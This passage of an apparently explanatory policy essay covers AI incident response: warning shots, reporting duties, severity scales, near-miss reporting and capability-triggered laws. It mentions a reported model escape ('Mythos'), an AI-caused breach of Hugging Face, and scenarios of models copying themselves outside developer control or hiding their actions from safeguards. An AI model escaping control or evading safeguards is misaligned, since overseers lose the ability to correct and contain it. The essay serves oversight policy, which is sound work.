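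These are good reasons not to count on a warning shot, but it would need to provoke such a strong reaction partly because the goal is a complete halt. A much milder reaction could be enough to bring about audits and incident reports. The Hugging Face breach was sudden, and nobody doubted that AI had caused it. Yet the head of Hugging Face concluded that defenders needed AI models with fewer restrictions, which is close to the reaction the doubters predict.

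Others argue that an incident persuades only people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills patients in dozens of hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Campaigners who take this view explain AI's dangers now, so that people will recognise an incident when it comes.

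Reactions to the July breach give this argument some support. Bearman saw the breach as a warning, but an article in Lawfare described OpenAI as advertising its models' capabilities as it apologised. Republican and Democratic legislatures similarly drew different lessons from mass shootings. But the explanation doesn't have to come first. The television drama about Horizon moved millions of viewers, many of whom knew little about the case, because it explained the story as it told it.

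A more hopeful view is that oversight of AI doesn't require a disaster. Concern about AI is rising anyway, and politicians have a personal reason to act, since a catastrophe could kill them too. The state AI laws are evidence that governments can act before a disaster, although New York's governor had the strictest part of her state's law removed. People who hold this view point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. This is weaker evidence, and a poor precedent for restraint, because governments used the knowledge to build the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union later both said they wanted to disarm, but couldn't agree on how.

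So far, incidents seem to have mainly helped people who already had a proposal. That is a reason to agree on a response before the next incident, and researchers have suggested several ways to do so.

### Incident duties fixed in advance

Current reporting rules mostly apply only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader duty. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Anything that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

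For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a programmer without security training break into a company's network. If such a programmer then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no one had lost anything. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and make every relevant developer fix the same weakness. Ortega borrows these steps from American rules on nuclear plants, genetic engineering and air accidents.

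Under this proposal, legislators don't have to foresee every kind of failure. But the developer writes the claims, and a vague claim is hard to disprove. The proposal also focuses on publicly released models, so an escape during an internal test might not count, though Ortega notes that the method could cover internal use.

The FRONTIER Act takes a more conventional approach, with a list of reportable events. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four triggers require no harm and that companies would have 72 hours to report. Agreeing on definitions could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

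Mengesha wants governments and companies to prepare their responses as well. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then spot gaps, such as each party expecting another to shut down the computers. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't do what it had promised.

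This borrows from nuclear safety and disease control, where countries agree beforehand on whom to notify and what terms to use. The triggers are hard to set, because repeated false alarms would discredit the plans and triggers set too high would let harm build up. Companies also want to stay flexible, so they may file plans that commit them to very little.

### Agreed thresholds for escalation

Someone also has to decide which reports need an urgent response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes a five-level severity scale for loss of control, based on intelligence agencies' warning systems. At level 3, people can still reverse the problem. At level 4 they may no longer be able to, perhaps because the model is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards. Under the scale, policymakers should step in before level 4, but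 the people applying it would have to judge whether a problem is reversible while it is still developing.

Gomez and colleagues tested a more detailed set of criteria on ten cases, some real and some constructed. Under these criteria, assistance with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of control would call for an international response even if nobody was hurt. This is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. The criteria also group incidents with the same cause, as EU rules for banks' computer failures do.

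Five of the ten cases met the criteria for an international response, two met those for a lower-level alert, and three met neither. The criteria worked well for a cyberattack with a clear beginning and cause. The deepfakes and the psychological harm met them only after Gomez and colleagues grouped many small incidents, and neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm. An alleged plot involving the poison ricin, a near miss, did not meet the criteria.

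For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method that banks use for fraud, tracking the normal rate and raising the alarm when it rises too far. Suppose regulators set the limit for signs of serious distress at 0.08% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A rise from 0.07% to 0.09%, or roughly 140,000 more people if the number of users stayed the same, would then trigger an investigation. The method requires companies to define distress in the same way, which they don't yet do. It also treats the starting rate as normal, so people could come to accept that level of harm, as NASA engineers gradually came to accept damaged seals.

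### Reporting near misses

Aviation authorities investigate near misses without trying to assign blame, so that people have less reason to hide them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Public incident databases can't fill the gap because they depend heavily on the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 automated-car incidents recorded in one such database over more than ten years. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and most months had no recorded incidents. California's compulsory collision reports were much more complete, and the state's mileage figures made it possible to calculate a collision rate.

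A mandatory reporting system for AI near misses might cover any case where a model got around a security control, even if it did nothing harmful afterwards. If such a system had existed in April, officials would have received a separate report of the Mythos escape.

A report can also be used as evidence in court. In September 2026 an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The next day Senator Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for any damage they cause, as Liu reported. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason not to look for them. A law could reduce this conflict by barring the report as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm.

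Another problem is that officials couldn't read all the reports if companies had to report every odd action by every agent. Companies also can't rely on software to find all the important incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A near-miss system therefore needs a way for users and employees to report too.

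### Laws that take effect at a measured capability

A legislature could also pass a strict rule now that would apply only once AI reached a certain level. Nobody would have to win a vote in the middle of a crisis, and companies would know what was coming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a voluntary version proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

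A fixed threshold for regulating AI works like a stock market circuit breaker, and it can also end up at the wrong level. The thresholds that the exchanges adopted in 1988 became too easy to reach as share prices rose, while a threshold for AI can be too hard to reach. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company used fewer than that for most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a law based on computing power could miss the models it was meant to cover.

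Pachocki's limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is more informative about the model than the amount of computing power is. But as Kaplan notes, it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

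Testing directly for dangerous abilities would make more sense, if the tests were good enough. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. That is a serious problem for measuring the pace of progress, but less so for a legal trigger, which requires only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model can escape from a standard test environment.

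Tests would be a bigger problem if they became too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how, by early 2026, models were scoring near the top of tests that developers had used to show that their models were not yet dangerous. Legislators could respond by applying the rule unless the developer proves that its model lacks the ability. A shortage of good tests would then lead to more oversight, though the rule would also cover some harmless models.

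Self-improvement is the hardest AI ability to measure and may be the one that matters most. Anthropic wants developers to agree on a way to slow down or pause together if AI begins to improve itself faster than society can manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that no agreed method yet exists for evaluating this, so companies could argue about whether they had reached the limit while their models continued to improve.
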